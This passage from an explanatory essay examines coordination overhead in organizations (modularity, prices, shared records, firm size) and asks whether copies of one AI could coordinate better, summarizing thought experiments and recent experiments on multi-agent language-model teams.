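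If only 16 suitable people lived nearby, market size would be the limit in both cases. Becker and Murphy think market size is less often the limit today. At most 15% of physicians in the nineteenth century were specialists, compared with over 75% in the United States when they wrote. They attribute the general growth of specialization mainly to greater knowledge and easier coordination.

They concede that some of their examples have other explanations. The pin factories, for example, may have made pins of different quality or served different towns. They also define coordination costs very broadly, including shirking and specialists who hold out for a larger share once everyone depends on them. Their argument therefore supports the view that combining people's work is expensive, but it does not separate the costs of communication from those of conflicting incentives.

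### Dividing work into modules

Modularity means dividing work into parts that people can do with little knowledge of the other parts. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, described many natural and social systems as "nearly decomposable", meaning that their parts affect one another only weakly. He compared them to a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Temperatures even out within a room in hours but between rooms in days, so after a few hours one thermometer per room is enough. Departments are like the rooms in that colleagues in the same department deal with each other constantly, while other departments mostly need a summary of their work.

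Simon also used an example of two watchmakers, whose watches have 1,000 parts each, to show how much time stable parts can save. Tempus has to start again whenever the phone rings, because an unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds units of ten parts, combines ten of those into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten of those, so a call ruins only the unit in progress. With a 1% chance of a call each time either adds a part, Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact calculation gives about 2,000.

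How much coordination a group avoids by dividing its work depends on where it draws the boundaries. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways to divide up a program that makes an alphabetical index. The usual way gave each step its own module: reading the lines of text, rearranging them, sorting them and printing them. But every module then depends on how the program stores the lines, so the programmers have to design the storage format together before they can start, and changing it later means changing every module.

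Parnas instead put each decision that was likely to change inside a single module. One module stores the lines, and the others call it to get a particular character, so their code doesn't depend on where that character is stored. The programmers only have to agree on how these calls work, so they can start working separately much sooner. The program keeps switching between modules, however, so it runs more slowly unless they build it carefully. One good programmer could write this program in a week or two, so Parnas's comparison illustrates the principle but does not measure how much time a large team would save.

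IBM applied modularity on a much larger scale in its System/360 computers. Engineers used to design each new computer from scratch, which made older programs hard to keep supporting. Harvard Gazette's *The impact of modularity on the computer industry* (2000) reports that Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School credit the System/360's modular design with solving this problem. The modular design did not make coordination easy everywhere, since the System/360's operating system was Brooks's late project.

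Modules also let a company improve one part without changing the others. Suppose a product has two parts, and a redesign of either is equally likely to make the product $10 million more valuable or $10 million less (invented figures). If the company can judge each part separately, it keeps only the improvements and gains an average of $5 million per part, or $10 million in total. If it has to accept or reject both redesigns together, it gains only when both succeed, for an average of $5 million. Modularity is therefore worth an extra $5 million, minus the cost of setting it up. Clark and Baldwin (2002) use a similar method in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, adding up the value of being able to improve each module and subtracting the cost of creating the architecture.

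Another drawback of fixing how a product's parts fit together is that other firms can then make compatible parts. The host of the podcast The Innovation Show describes modularizing a product as inviting future competitors into existence.

Boundaries between teams can also determine what they are able to design. Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, argued that an organization's designs copy its communication structure, a claim programmers call Conway's law. Two parts of a system can work together only if the people who designed them agreed on how. In one of his examples, a firm assigned five people to write one compiler (a program that translates code) and three to write another. The first ran in five phases and the second in three.

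*Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) tested Conway's law by comparing pairs of programs that did the same job, one developed by a company and the other by a loosely organized open-source community. The open-source program was more modular in every pair. A change to one component could affect up to eight times as much of the company's program as of the open-source one. These results fit Conway's law, but the cause could also run the other way, because scattered volunteers may succeed only with programs that are already modular.

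A company that organizes its teams around its product's current modules may struggle when the best design connects the parts differently. MacCormack and colleagues cite a 1990 study in which Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark examined makers of photolithography equipment, which prints circuits on chips. The market leader changed with each new generation of equipment because established firms responded poorly to changes in how the components fit together.

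### Using prices instead of instructions

Prices can coordinate people who never speak to each other. In a 1945 essay, the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of tin becoming scarce. The price rises and manufacturers use less, although most don't know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. A central planner would have to find out what every manufacturer could do without, and much of that knowledge is local or hard to put into words.

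Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets work so well. He answered that markets are costly to use too, because buyers have to find suppliers and negotiate contracts. A firm does work itself when that is cheaper than buying it.

General Motors, for example, can buy car doors from a supplier without managing the supplier's staff. But if the supplier buys tools to make doors for one model, it may have no other customer for them, and General Motors may have no other source. Either can then demand better terms. Contracts can limit this, but someone has to write and enforce them. Becker and Murphy also point out that firms often locate near their trading partners, as in Silicon Valley, to make dealing with them cheaper, so firms evidently need more information than prices provide.

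Cheaper communication does not necessarily favor markets over firms. Diana recalls in *The Changing Architecture Of Coordination* that many people in the 1980s and 1990s expected electronic networks to weaken large firms. Many firms instead grew much larger, partly because the networks also made them cheaper to manage.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect AI to push further in this direction. AI can record knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads and analyze more of it than a human head office could. A head office also needs only one link to each branch, far fewer links than the branches would need to deal with one another directly. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms and less independence for local managers. They find early evidence largely consistent with this, but the studies linking industry concentration to technology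 are about earlier information technology.

### Shared records

People can also look something up instead of asking a colleague. With a shared reservation system, for example, an airline's booking agents can see which seats are free without phoning each other.

A shared record has to stay correct when many people change it. If two agents try to sell the same seat, one has to wait, and every copy of the record has to show the sale. Gunther lists online reservation systems among the hardest applications to scale up, because they have both the waiting delay σ and the overhead per pair κ. Searches that only read data have neither. An organization can therefore let almost any number of people consult a record, but it needs rules about who may edit what.

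A long record, like the OS/360 project workbook, also takes time to read.

### Why huge firms can still prosper

Walmart employs about two million people and makes a profit. If coordination overhead grew with the number of pairs of employees, a firm of that size could not function, so its success is a serious objection to treating overhead as the limit on organizations.

The objection does rule out a fixed overhead per pair of people. For output to keep rising up to 100,000 people, κ would have to be below about one in ten billion. A team of 100 with that κ would lose about a millionth of its output, which is too little to notice. Small teams do notice their overhead, so the same κ can't describe both them and large firms. Large firms avoid most of the overhead by using layers of management, modules, prices and records to reduce how many people have to deal with each other.

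Sublinear returns don't imply a ceiling either. With a λ of 0.8, adding people always raises output. But in a group of 100,000, each person would produce only a tenth as much as someone working alone, which would hardly cover normal wages. Large firms must either make up the loss in other ways, such as specialization and better equipment, or have a higher λ than researchers found for open-source projects.

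Organizations also take on more work as they grow. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) makes this point about computers. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories ran three programs on 1,024 processors, and 0.4 to 0.8% of the work was serial. Amdahl's law predicts speedups of roughly 110 to 200. The engineers reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 because they gave the larger machine larger problems, and the serial part hardly grew.

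Walmart likewise uses its two million people to run thousands of stores, whose work is mostly separate, rather than to run one store faster. Its size shows that coordination overhead sets no fixed ceiling on how much an organization can do, but we can learn little from it about how fast an organization can finish a single job whose parts depend on each other. A drug company with ten times as many chemists may be able to test ten times as many compounds, but it can't finish a two-year trial in ten weeks.

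## Why might copies of one AI coordinate better than people?

Management layers, modules and shared records help people work together even though newcomers know little about the project and nobody can take in everything their colleagues know. Some of these limits might not apply to an AI, because its owner can copy it after it has learned the job.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Collective superintelligence* defines his term of the same name as a system of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing thinking system across many very general fields. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, explains that adding minds or organizing the existing ones better improves such a system.

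Two other writers considered emulations, programs that imitate a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, asked how groups of copied emulations might cooperate, and Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, described an economy that runs on emulations. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied similar reasoning to the successors of today's language models in a 2025 essay, *What fully automated firms will look like*, though he was only "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. All four were predicting how systems that did not exist yet would behave, and researchers have since measured only a few of the things they discussed.

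### Training one worker and copying it

A computer can quickly make any number of copies of a trained program, while each new person is born helpless and with none of their parents' knowledge. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints an excerpt from Bostrom's book that lists this among ten advantages of digital minds. Five years of training spread over a thousand copies comes to less than two days per copy. Patel therefore expects firms to give their AI workers far more training than any human employee gets, including detailed knowledge of every system the company uses. A firm could also copy a whole team that works well together.

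Shulman suggested saving a worker's state at its most productive moment. If a job takes a while to understand, the firm could save the state again once the worker has learned the background, then start a copy from that state for each short subtask. Shulman guessed that this could raise productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Part of that gain comes from avoiding human fatigue, so it wouldn't apply to language models, but they could still benefit from starting with the background already loaded. But Hanson notes that a copy that ends after one task has no chance to learn from it.

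General skill is also different from knowledge of a particular project. A copy of an excellent programmer doesn't know why a company's billing system makes an exception for one customer. Somebody has to explain that or write it down, but if every later copy starts from a state that includes the explanation, this only has to be done once per project rather than once per newcomer. The copies still have to be updated when the project changes.

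### Understanding each other's messages

Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so they should associate the same things with a word or abbreviation, while people from different departments often associate different things with it. Patel expects copies to eventually exchange their internal representations instead of text, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". But he suggests in a footnote that they may do better to keep using discrete symbols like words, because having to compress a thought helps turn it into a useful insight.

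Copies of one AI may need fewer messages than people do to coordinate, since two copies with the same information will often make the same choice without discussing it. They still have to keep each other informed, much as colleagues do, because their contexts (the text each has to work from) begin to differ once they start different tasks. A copy that has never seen a new file format can't follow an instruction to use it, even if it has the same weights as the copy that wrote the instruction.

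Copies also read and write much faster than people, but each can consider only a limited amount of text at once. The models that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe could consider up to about a million tokens in 2025, or a couple of thousand pages. A token is a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Suppose every copy in a team writes a daily report of 2,000 tokens and reads everyone else's. Ten copies would read 90 reports a day in total, while a thousand would read 999,000. Each of the thousand copies would have to read about two million tokens a day, twice what it can consider at once.

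Faster reading reduces the time each message takes, but the number of messages still grows with the number of pairs. A large team of copies would therefore need some of the same remedies as a large company, such as summaries, modules, or a shared record that each copy can search. Searching the record uses less of a copy's context than reading all of it, but the copy can miss a warning it had no reason to look for.

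### Combining what copies learn

Bostrom imagined a billion copies synchronizing their databases so that each knows everything any of them learned in the previous hour. He added that this requires a standard format for memories, so it would not work between just any two AI systems. In Patel's version, a central AI modeled on Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, constantly sends out specialized copies and reabsorbs what they learn.

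Hanson had already questioned this idea in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a blog post about Shulman's paper. Copies that adapt to different tasks may be hard to merge into one mind that keeps all the adaptations. A single copy that does best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist.

Researchers can test a simple form of merging on language models. They fine-tune several copies of a model, training each further on its own kind of work, and then combine the weights into a single model. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) reports that longer specialization can make merging harder. Image-recognition models averaged 88.4% accuracy on their own tasks after 256 steps of fine-tuning and 90.0% after 2,048. But with three of the merging methods, combining the less specialized models produced a model about 3% more accurate. The effect was larger for language tasks.

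The benefit of merging more models also levels off. In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), most of the achievable improvement came from the first five or six models.

A more recent result is more favorable to Patel's idea. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) adapted five specialists, in following instructions, writing code, mathematics, safety and working in several languages, to reduce interference before merging them. The best merged models did about 3 to 5% better on average than the specialists did in their own subjects. So merging can preserve what specialists have learned, at least with five specialists made from fairly small models, though Patel's firm would have to merge thousands or millions of copies.

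It could instead collect written lessons from all the copies, train one model on them, and replace every copy with the new version. This avoids merging weights, but someone or something has to decide which lessons are correct and important enough to include, and every copy will learn any false lesson that is included.

### Making the same mistakes

Similarity makes it easier for copies to understand each other but harder for them to catch each other's errors. Suppose ten reviewers each have a 10% chance of missing a particular flaw. The chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they are copies that always make the same mistakes. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because language models choose their words partly at random and may work from different contexts.

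A firm could give its copies different information or use several different models. Hanson expects the members of an emulation team to be similar in characteristics like age but to have varied sources of information and styles of thinking. However, the more the members differ, the more they have to explain to each other, so a firm that wants more independent workers loses some of the benefits of identical ones.

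### Do copies want the same thing?

Employers spend a lot on supervision and incentives because employees have aims of their own. Bostrom argued that a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid conflicts between their aims. Shulman proposed that a firm could keep the goal common by thoroughly testing copies of one saved state, including in staged situations, and then running only copies of that state. The firm would replace each copy after a short time, before experience could change the copy's values.

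Patel also expects no conflict of interest between an automated firm and its workers. But he thinks the conflict between management and shareholders would get worse, because an AI chief executive would know everything about the firm, while shareholders would know no more than they do now.

Copies with the same values can still have conflicting goals. Two copies that are each told to get as much money as possible for their own department will fight over the budget, even though their motives are identical. Even copies that start with a common goal may not keep it. Hanson argued that parts of a large system that adapt to local conditions may develop different values, and that finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. Shulman's resets would limit this, but they would also discard what each copy has learned.

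Hanson also pointed out that people with perfectly matched values can still coordinate badly. Simon's ten boatbuilders may all want the boat to float, but they still need to agree on a design.

Training the copies as a team may not be easy either. *AGIs as collectives* (Ngo, 2020) describes a problem with rewarding all members for the team's result. An agent that tries a new skill may disrupt the others at first, which lowers the team's reward and teaches the agent to stop trying the skill.

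*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested how AI models treat supposed copies of themselves by having pairs of models play a 20-round game. Each player received 10 points a round and chose how many to put into a common pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally, so a player got back only 0.8 points for each point it put in. Both players ended the round with 10 points if they kept everything and 16 if they both contributed everything. The researchers told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and others that they were playing themselves.

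When instructed to put collective welfare first, all four models contributed less if they believed they were playing themselves. The average drop ranged from 0.4 to 2.8 points a round. The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped repeating the rules every round, with average changes ranging from a drop of 0.5 points to a rise of 0.4.

No model in these games was really playing itself, and the models date from 2024 and 2025 and are now old. We can learn little from the games about how well real copies would cooperate on a shared job. But they are evidence against assuming that a model will cooperate just because it thinks its partner is a copy.

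### Ten people or ten copies

A hypothetical example shows which kinds of overhead copying removes. Ten people have 50 person-months of work left that they can divide among themselves. They must then run a product trial that takes a month however many people help, so they will finish in six months.

The manager could add ten people, who would spend a month learning the project while five of the original team trained them. Or the manager could add ten copies of an AI agent that has already learned the project, each of which does as much work as one person. In both cases, redividing the work takes 5 person-months. Everyone also loses a tenth of their output to communicating with ten more colleagues, so the team of 20 does the work of 18.

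| | Ten more people | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Time newcomers need to learn | 1 month | 0 |
| Trainers' lost work | 5 person-months | 0 |
| Redividing the work | 5 person-months | 5 person-months |
| Extra communication | 10% of output | 10% of output |
| Final trial | 1 month | 1 month |
| Total time to finish | 4.8 months | 4.1 months |

If the manager adds people, the five who are not training them spend the first month redividing the work. All 50 person-months of work still remain after that, and the team of twenty needs 2.8 months to do them and another month for the trial. Copies can start at once, and the team does 55 person-months of work in 3.1 months before running the trial. Of Brooks's three kinds of overhead, copying removes training but not redividing the work or communication.

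The three weeks that copying saves matter most near the deadline. If only 15 person-months of divisible work remain, the original team will finish in 2.5 months. Adding ten people delays the finish to 2.8 months, as Brooks warned, but adding ten copies of an agent shortens it to 2.1. This works only if an agent already knows the project. Otherwise one agent has to learn it first, though training one agent takes fewer trainers than training ten people.

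In much larger teams, communication matters more than training. In the example, each added colleague takes up 1% of every member's time, so adding a hundred copies would use up all of it. If copies communicated efficiently enough to reduce this to 0.01%, adding a hundred would take only 1% of each member's time, but adding ten thousand would again take all of it. The manager would have to organize the copies so that most of them never deal with each other.

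Adding copies cannot shorten the final trial or speed up thinking that has to happen in order. *Superintelligence 5* compares a person who works ten times as fast with ten people who work at normal speed. The fast person finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while the ten people together find it only a little sooner than one. Faster AI can therefore speed up a chain of reasoning, but neither speed nor more copies can shorten the wait for a machine to wear out or a patient to recover.

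### Could copies run a whole company?

Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of one AI chief executive, which would plan every product and review every change to the company's code. Because the firm could always run more copies, the number of people a human executive can direct would no longer limit it. Hanson also expects each manager to oversee more people and firms to be larger, but he predicts that those firms will put more effort into coordination than today's firms do. That would fit Becker and Murphy's model, in which easier coordination makes it worthwhile to divide the work among more specialists.

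A firm run this way would need at its center the local knowledge that Hayek thought no planner could gather. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reopen the question with a model of a headquarters and *N* branches. The headquarters can process information from only *K* of the branches, and coordination multiplies the value of extra effort in those branches by *g*. If a branch manager works without the headquarters, effort keeps only a fraction *α* of the value it has when the two work together. For similar branches, central ownership is sure to be better if

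*g* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Suppose there are 100 branches and *α* is 0.5. If the headquarters can process 20 branches, a *g* above 7.6 is enough to make central ownership better. If AI lets the headquarters process all 100, a *g* above 1.5 is enough. Central ownership may still be better when *g* is lower.

The model assumes that headquarters can obtain the local knowledge. Some firms managed this long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make this easier, but they accept that machines may do badly in rare situations with little data. Distance also limits central control. A rover on Mars has to make its own decisions because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive.

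The model also treats the headquarters as a single decision maker with a capacity of *K*. If a thousand copies do its work, they have to coordinate before the headquarters can benefit from seeing every branch. The model therefore shows what follows if a central AI can process all that information together, but not whether a group of copies can.

Patel accepts one argument for markets, which is that a firm can plan efficiently and still make things nobody wants, so it needs profits and losses as an outside test. This test may matter even more when every manager is a copy of the same AI, because the copies are likely to misjudge customers in the same way.

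### Will groups of AI agents need institutions?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), three researchers at Google, argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that copies of one AI will coordinate better than people. They say intelligence has always come from interaction between different perspectives, so building one enormous mind is the wrong aim. An agent facing a hard problem can already start new copies of itself, give them different subtasks and combine the results. Evans and colleagues think doing this with billions of agents will require roles, norms and institutions. A courtroom, for example, works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, regardless of who fills them.

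Their main evidence comes from an earlier study of how individual models reason. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 tended to produce something like a debate between different points of view when working on hard problems, and encouraging this made them more accurate. This suggests that disagreement is useful, but the disagreement occurred within single models, so the study does not show that teams of copies need institutions. The argument about institutions relies mostly on an analogy with human societies.

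People need rules partly because their interests conflict and newcomers don't know how things work. Copies of one AI may have less trouble with both, but they still have to know which of them is changing a file, whose version counts when two disagree, and who checks the result. Assigning roles settles these questions in advance, so the copies don't have to work them out in every conversation.

Some early support for this comes from Harvard, where researchers built a system in which AI agents coordinate through market-like rules and gradually take on specialized roles. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* reports that they used it for tasks in mathematics, finance, scientific research and computer hardware design, and presents the work as support for the idea that better rules can make groups of models more capable.

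Groups of AI agents could also change their rules more easily than people can. Ngo expects that such a group could redesign its own structure to improve the flow of information. A company that reorganizes has to retrain its staff and deal with people who lose influence. A team of copies could try two structures in one day, starting each time from the same saved state, and keep the one that worked better.

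## What do controlled experiments on AI agent teams show?

Researchers can now test some of the predictions about teams of AI copies by giving the same task to one agent and to a team of agents running on the same model.

### Which tasks gain from a team?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and structure. Most teams had three agents doing the work.

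| Structure | How it works | Turns per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 7 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Agents never communicate, and a program puts their answers together | 11 | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | Agents debate until they agree | 26 | 47.7% |
| Centralized | A lead agent assigns work and checks the results | 28 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | A lead agent, plus messages between the others | 44 | 45.2% |

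Every kind of team took more turns (rounds of reasoning and response) than a single agent, but none solved noticeably more tasks on average.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. In the next table, +81% means that the success rate rose from 35% to 63%.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Change with an independent team | Change with a centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions for a junior financial analyst | 35% | +57% | +81% |
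| Finding information across websites | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing reported software bugs | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |
| Routine office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |

Decentralized teams did best on the web searches (+9%) and the office tasks (+6%). The results for command-line work and bug fixes are much less certain, because each model attempted only 20 tasks of each type.

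Teams gained most on the financial questions because these were easy to divide. To assess a merger, one agent could read the news, another could read the company's official filings, and a third could examine the effect on operations, while a lead agent combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and covered less.

Crafting in Minecraft requires steps to be done in order. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up the recipe is quick and every agent can see the inventory, so the first two agents had nothing useful to do, and their messages used tokens.

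Kim and colleagues kept the total number of tokens about the same for teams and single agents, around 4,800 per task. This stops teams from winning just by using more tokens, but it also leaves each member with fewer tokens than an agent working alone. The experiments therefore test whether dividing a fixed amount of thinking among several agents helps. In practice, adding agents usually adds computing power too, so a team could do worse in this comparison and still finish sooner when every agent has a full budget.

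The fixed budget matters more as teams grow. Kim and colleagues estimated that a team of *n* agents takes about

2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

turns, which is 24 for three agents and 69 for six. They concluded that beyond three or four agents, each has too few tokens left for its own work. But they fitted the formula mostly to small teams, and when they tried up to nine agents, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

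### Does a team help when one agent is already good?

Kim and colleagues also concluded that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They used a statistical model in which the benefit of adding agents depends mainly on

0.040 − 0.236*P*,

where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The benefit turns negative when *P* exceeds 0.17, which they convert to a success rate of roughly 45%.

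The threshold is much less certain than it sounds, though it makes sense that a good agent leaves a team less room to improve. The value 0.040 could plausibly be anything from −0.074 to 0.155, which would move the threshold a long way. When Kim and colleagues allowed for having only six benchmarks, the evidence that the benefit shrinks as *P* rises was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.105). They call the threshold their most robust finding, but the stricter test gave the strongest support to another result, that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do well. The raw results also have exceptions. Decentralized teams gained a little on office tasks, where single agents already succeeded 63% of the time, and centralized teams gained nothing on web searches, where single agents succeeded 32% of the time.

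### How do errors spread?

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralized teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. They estimated these figures from logs of the agents' work, and the figures measure how much extra work errors caused, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, which is only 1.2 times as many failures.

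Independent teams did badly partly because the researchers combined their answers with a program that didn't compare them or take a vote, so one agent's mistake went straight into the result. In a centralized team, the lead agent could catch such mistakes. In 8.3% of cases, centralized teams left out facts they had already established, compared with 24.1% for independent teams and 16 to 25% for single agents.

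Checking created some new errors, such as misunderstood messages and conflicts over who does what. These affected 1.8% of cases in centralized teams but 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication rules. A lead agent therefore seems useful as a checker, but letting the other agents message each other directly caused more confusion than it prevented.

### How many independent opinions does a team have?

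Checking and voting work best when agents make different mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) uses a measure called effective team size, the number of independent agents that would give as much evidence as the team's correlated agents.

Suppose each agent answers a question correctly with probability *p*. The share of correct answers in a team of *N* independent agents has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*, so larger teams give steadier results. If the results of any two agents have a correlation of ρ (rho), the variance is 1 + (*N* − 1)ρ times as large. A team of independent agents with the same variance would have

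*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

members. Thirty agents with a correlation of 0.8 therefore count as 30/(1 + 29 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent agents. Ten such agents also count as about 1.2, and no number of them can count as more than 1/0.8, or 1.25.

The effective size can keep growing only if the correlation falls as the team gets larger. Bertalanič and Fortuna assume that ρ equals *cN*^(−β), where *c* sets the level of correlation and β (beta) sets how fast it falls. There are three possibilities:

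- If β is 0, the effective size approaches a ceiling of 1/*c*.
- If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, roughly as *N*^β/*c*.
- If β is 1 or more, the effective size grows in proportion to the team.

The table shows how much this matters in large teams when *c* is 0.5 (a value chosen for illustration).

| β | 10 agents count as | 100 agents count as | 1,000 agents count as |
|---|---|---|---|
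| 0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 11 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 67 | 667 |

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested which case applies by having teams of up to 30 agents answer questions. Each agent first answered alone, then revised its answer twice, either after reading the other agents' answers in a debate or, in another version, after rereading only its own. They measured how varied the final answers were on a scale where complete agreement scores 1 and an even split between two answers scores 2.

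| Questions | 30 agents debating, one model | 30 agents debating, three models | 30 agents rereading their own answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard multiple choice, various subjects | 1.12 | 1.34 | 1.21 |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 1.15 | 1.27 | 1.29 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 1.79 | 2.25 | 6.10 |

When agents debated, variety leveled off as teams grew on all three sets of questions. On the hard multiple-choice questions, thirty debating agents produced barely more variety than one. Variety kept growing with team size only on the arithmetic problems, and only when agents worked alone, with β at about 0.25.

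That extra variety helped little, because it came largely from different wrong answers. When the teams voted on the arithmetic problems, their accuracy rose from about 10% before revising to 28% after rereading and 26% after debating, and that two-point difference could easily be chance. The gain therefore seems to come from taking another look. Debate also used at least ten times as many input tokens per effective agent as rereading.

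Debate can also make mistakes harder to correct, because a vote cannot fix a mistake that every agent makes. After debating the graduate-level science questions, all thirty agents gave the same wrong answer 48% of the time, compared with 11% when they instead read answers to unrelated questions.

Limiting how much agents read slows this convergence. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's model, disagreement shrinks by a constant factor for each answer an agent reads from another agent. Reading two answers in each of four rounds should therefore have about the same effect as reading four answers in each of two rounds. Their measurements roughly fit the model, but fit it poorly when there is only one round.

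Using three different models increased variety on all three sets of questions, but thirty agents never counted as more than 2.25. More variety doesn't guarantee better answers, since a weak model can add variety by making unusual mistakes. When Kim and colleagues mixed models in centralized teams for web searches, success rates were on average 12.6 percentage points lower than with the stronger model alone, though mixing raised them by 2 points in decentralized teams.

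Bertalanič and Fortuna mostly used small models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, and had every agent in a team answer the same question without tools. Companies mostly want agents to do different parts of a project, where similarity between agents matters less. If ten agents would all write the same good billing program, a company gains nothing by asking all ten for it, but it can still have each agent write a different program. Effective team size therefore limits what a company gains from voting and checking, but not how much work it can divide among agents.

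For the same reason, the comparison with the human Ringelmann effect is only an analogy. Fitting the same formula to data on people pulling ropes, shouting and mapping disasters gives correlations of 0.02 to 0.35, compared with 0.56 to 0.85 for the debating agents. But the human data measure how much people produced, while the AI data measure how varied the answers were.

### Is eight the best number of agents?

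In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) varied team size on a task that agents can divide. Teams of 1 to 32 agents, all running on the model Kimi K2, built eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library catalog. The number of tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose.

In the experiment, total tokens rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent used the fewest, and this result does not make eight the best team size. Suppose one agent builds a shop with 100,000 tokens, and eight agents build the same shop with 400,000 (invented figures). Tokens per agent have halved, but the total has quadrupled. A larger team could still be worth the extra tokens if it finished sooner or built a better shop, but Wu and colleagues note that their measure does not account for speed or quality.

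The rise beyond eight agents is more informative because it means total tokens were growing faster than the team, as one would expect if agents had to use more and more tokens to keep up with each other. Wu and colleagues then tried a version of Brooks's surgical team, with a coordinator and specialists who rarely contact each other directly. It used about as many tokens as existing ways of organizing agents and produced work of similar quality, but took longer.

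### What happens on longer projects?

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) covers much larger teams. In one test, 45 agents looked for security bugs in 15 open-source projects. They shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and chose where to look. For comparison, other agents worked independently, each searching a part of the code assigned by the researchers.

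With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating team found 266 bugs using 27 million tokens, or about 10 per million, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3 per million. But the independent agents were supposed to search only the core code, and roughly half of the team's bugs were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods about equally efficient. The team's advantage may therefore come from its freedom to search where bugs were easy to find, which independent agents could have had too.

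The test is still encouraging for large teams. The team's agents built their own tools, specialized in different kinds of bugs, and kept finding new ones at a roughly constant rate. Anthropic calls the two methods complementary because they had only 12 bugs in common. But the independent agents found only 21 bugs, more than half of which the team also found, so they added just nine to the team's 266.

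Searching for bugs is easy to divide, because if one agent misses a bug, the others' work isn't affected. Anthropic also had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, whose parts have to fit together. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed changes that made it into the game fell steeply as teams grew. Teams of 80 proposed 876 and 980 changes, but many conflicted and the agents abandoned them.

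Teams using the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes into the game. They avoided conflicts by mostly keeping to their own files, which Anthropic describes as hardly working together at all. That seems too harsh, since modularity reduces the need for coordination among people in the same way, by giving each worker a separate part. Sonnet 5 was the only model that often edited files other agents had written and still got most of its changes accepted.

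However, all the games were bad, with baffling controls and speeds people couldn't play at. The experiment therefore shows that newer models are better at avoiding conflicting changes, but not that they can build a good product together. Teams did about equally well whether Anthropic told them to form their own groups, specified the groups or put one agent in charge as chief executive.

Similar agents also tend to get in each other's way by making the same choice. When 30 agents started on an early version of the game at the same time, 18 of them named their separate copies of the code "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked agents to work together but each create something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar problems. In another test, agents shared a computer system that could run only a limited number of jobs. They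 sent it up to 2.4 million requests in one run, and the system accepted 117.

This similarity helps when agents need to agree, but to make different choices, they need a rule that tells them apart, such as one that gives each agent a number and a time slot.

### Who takes care of the whole?

Dividing work can also leave nobody responsible for the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents and teams on writing a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

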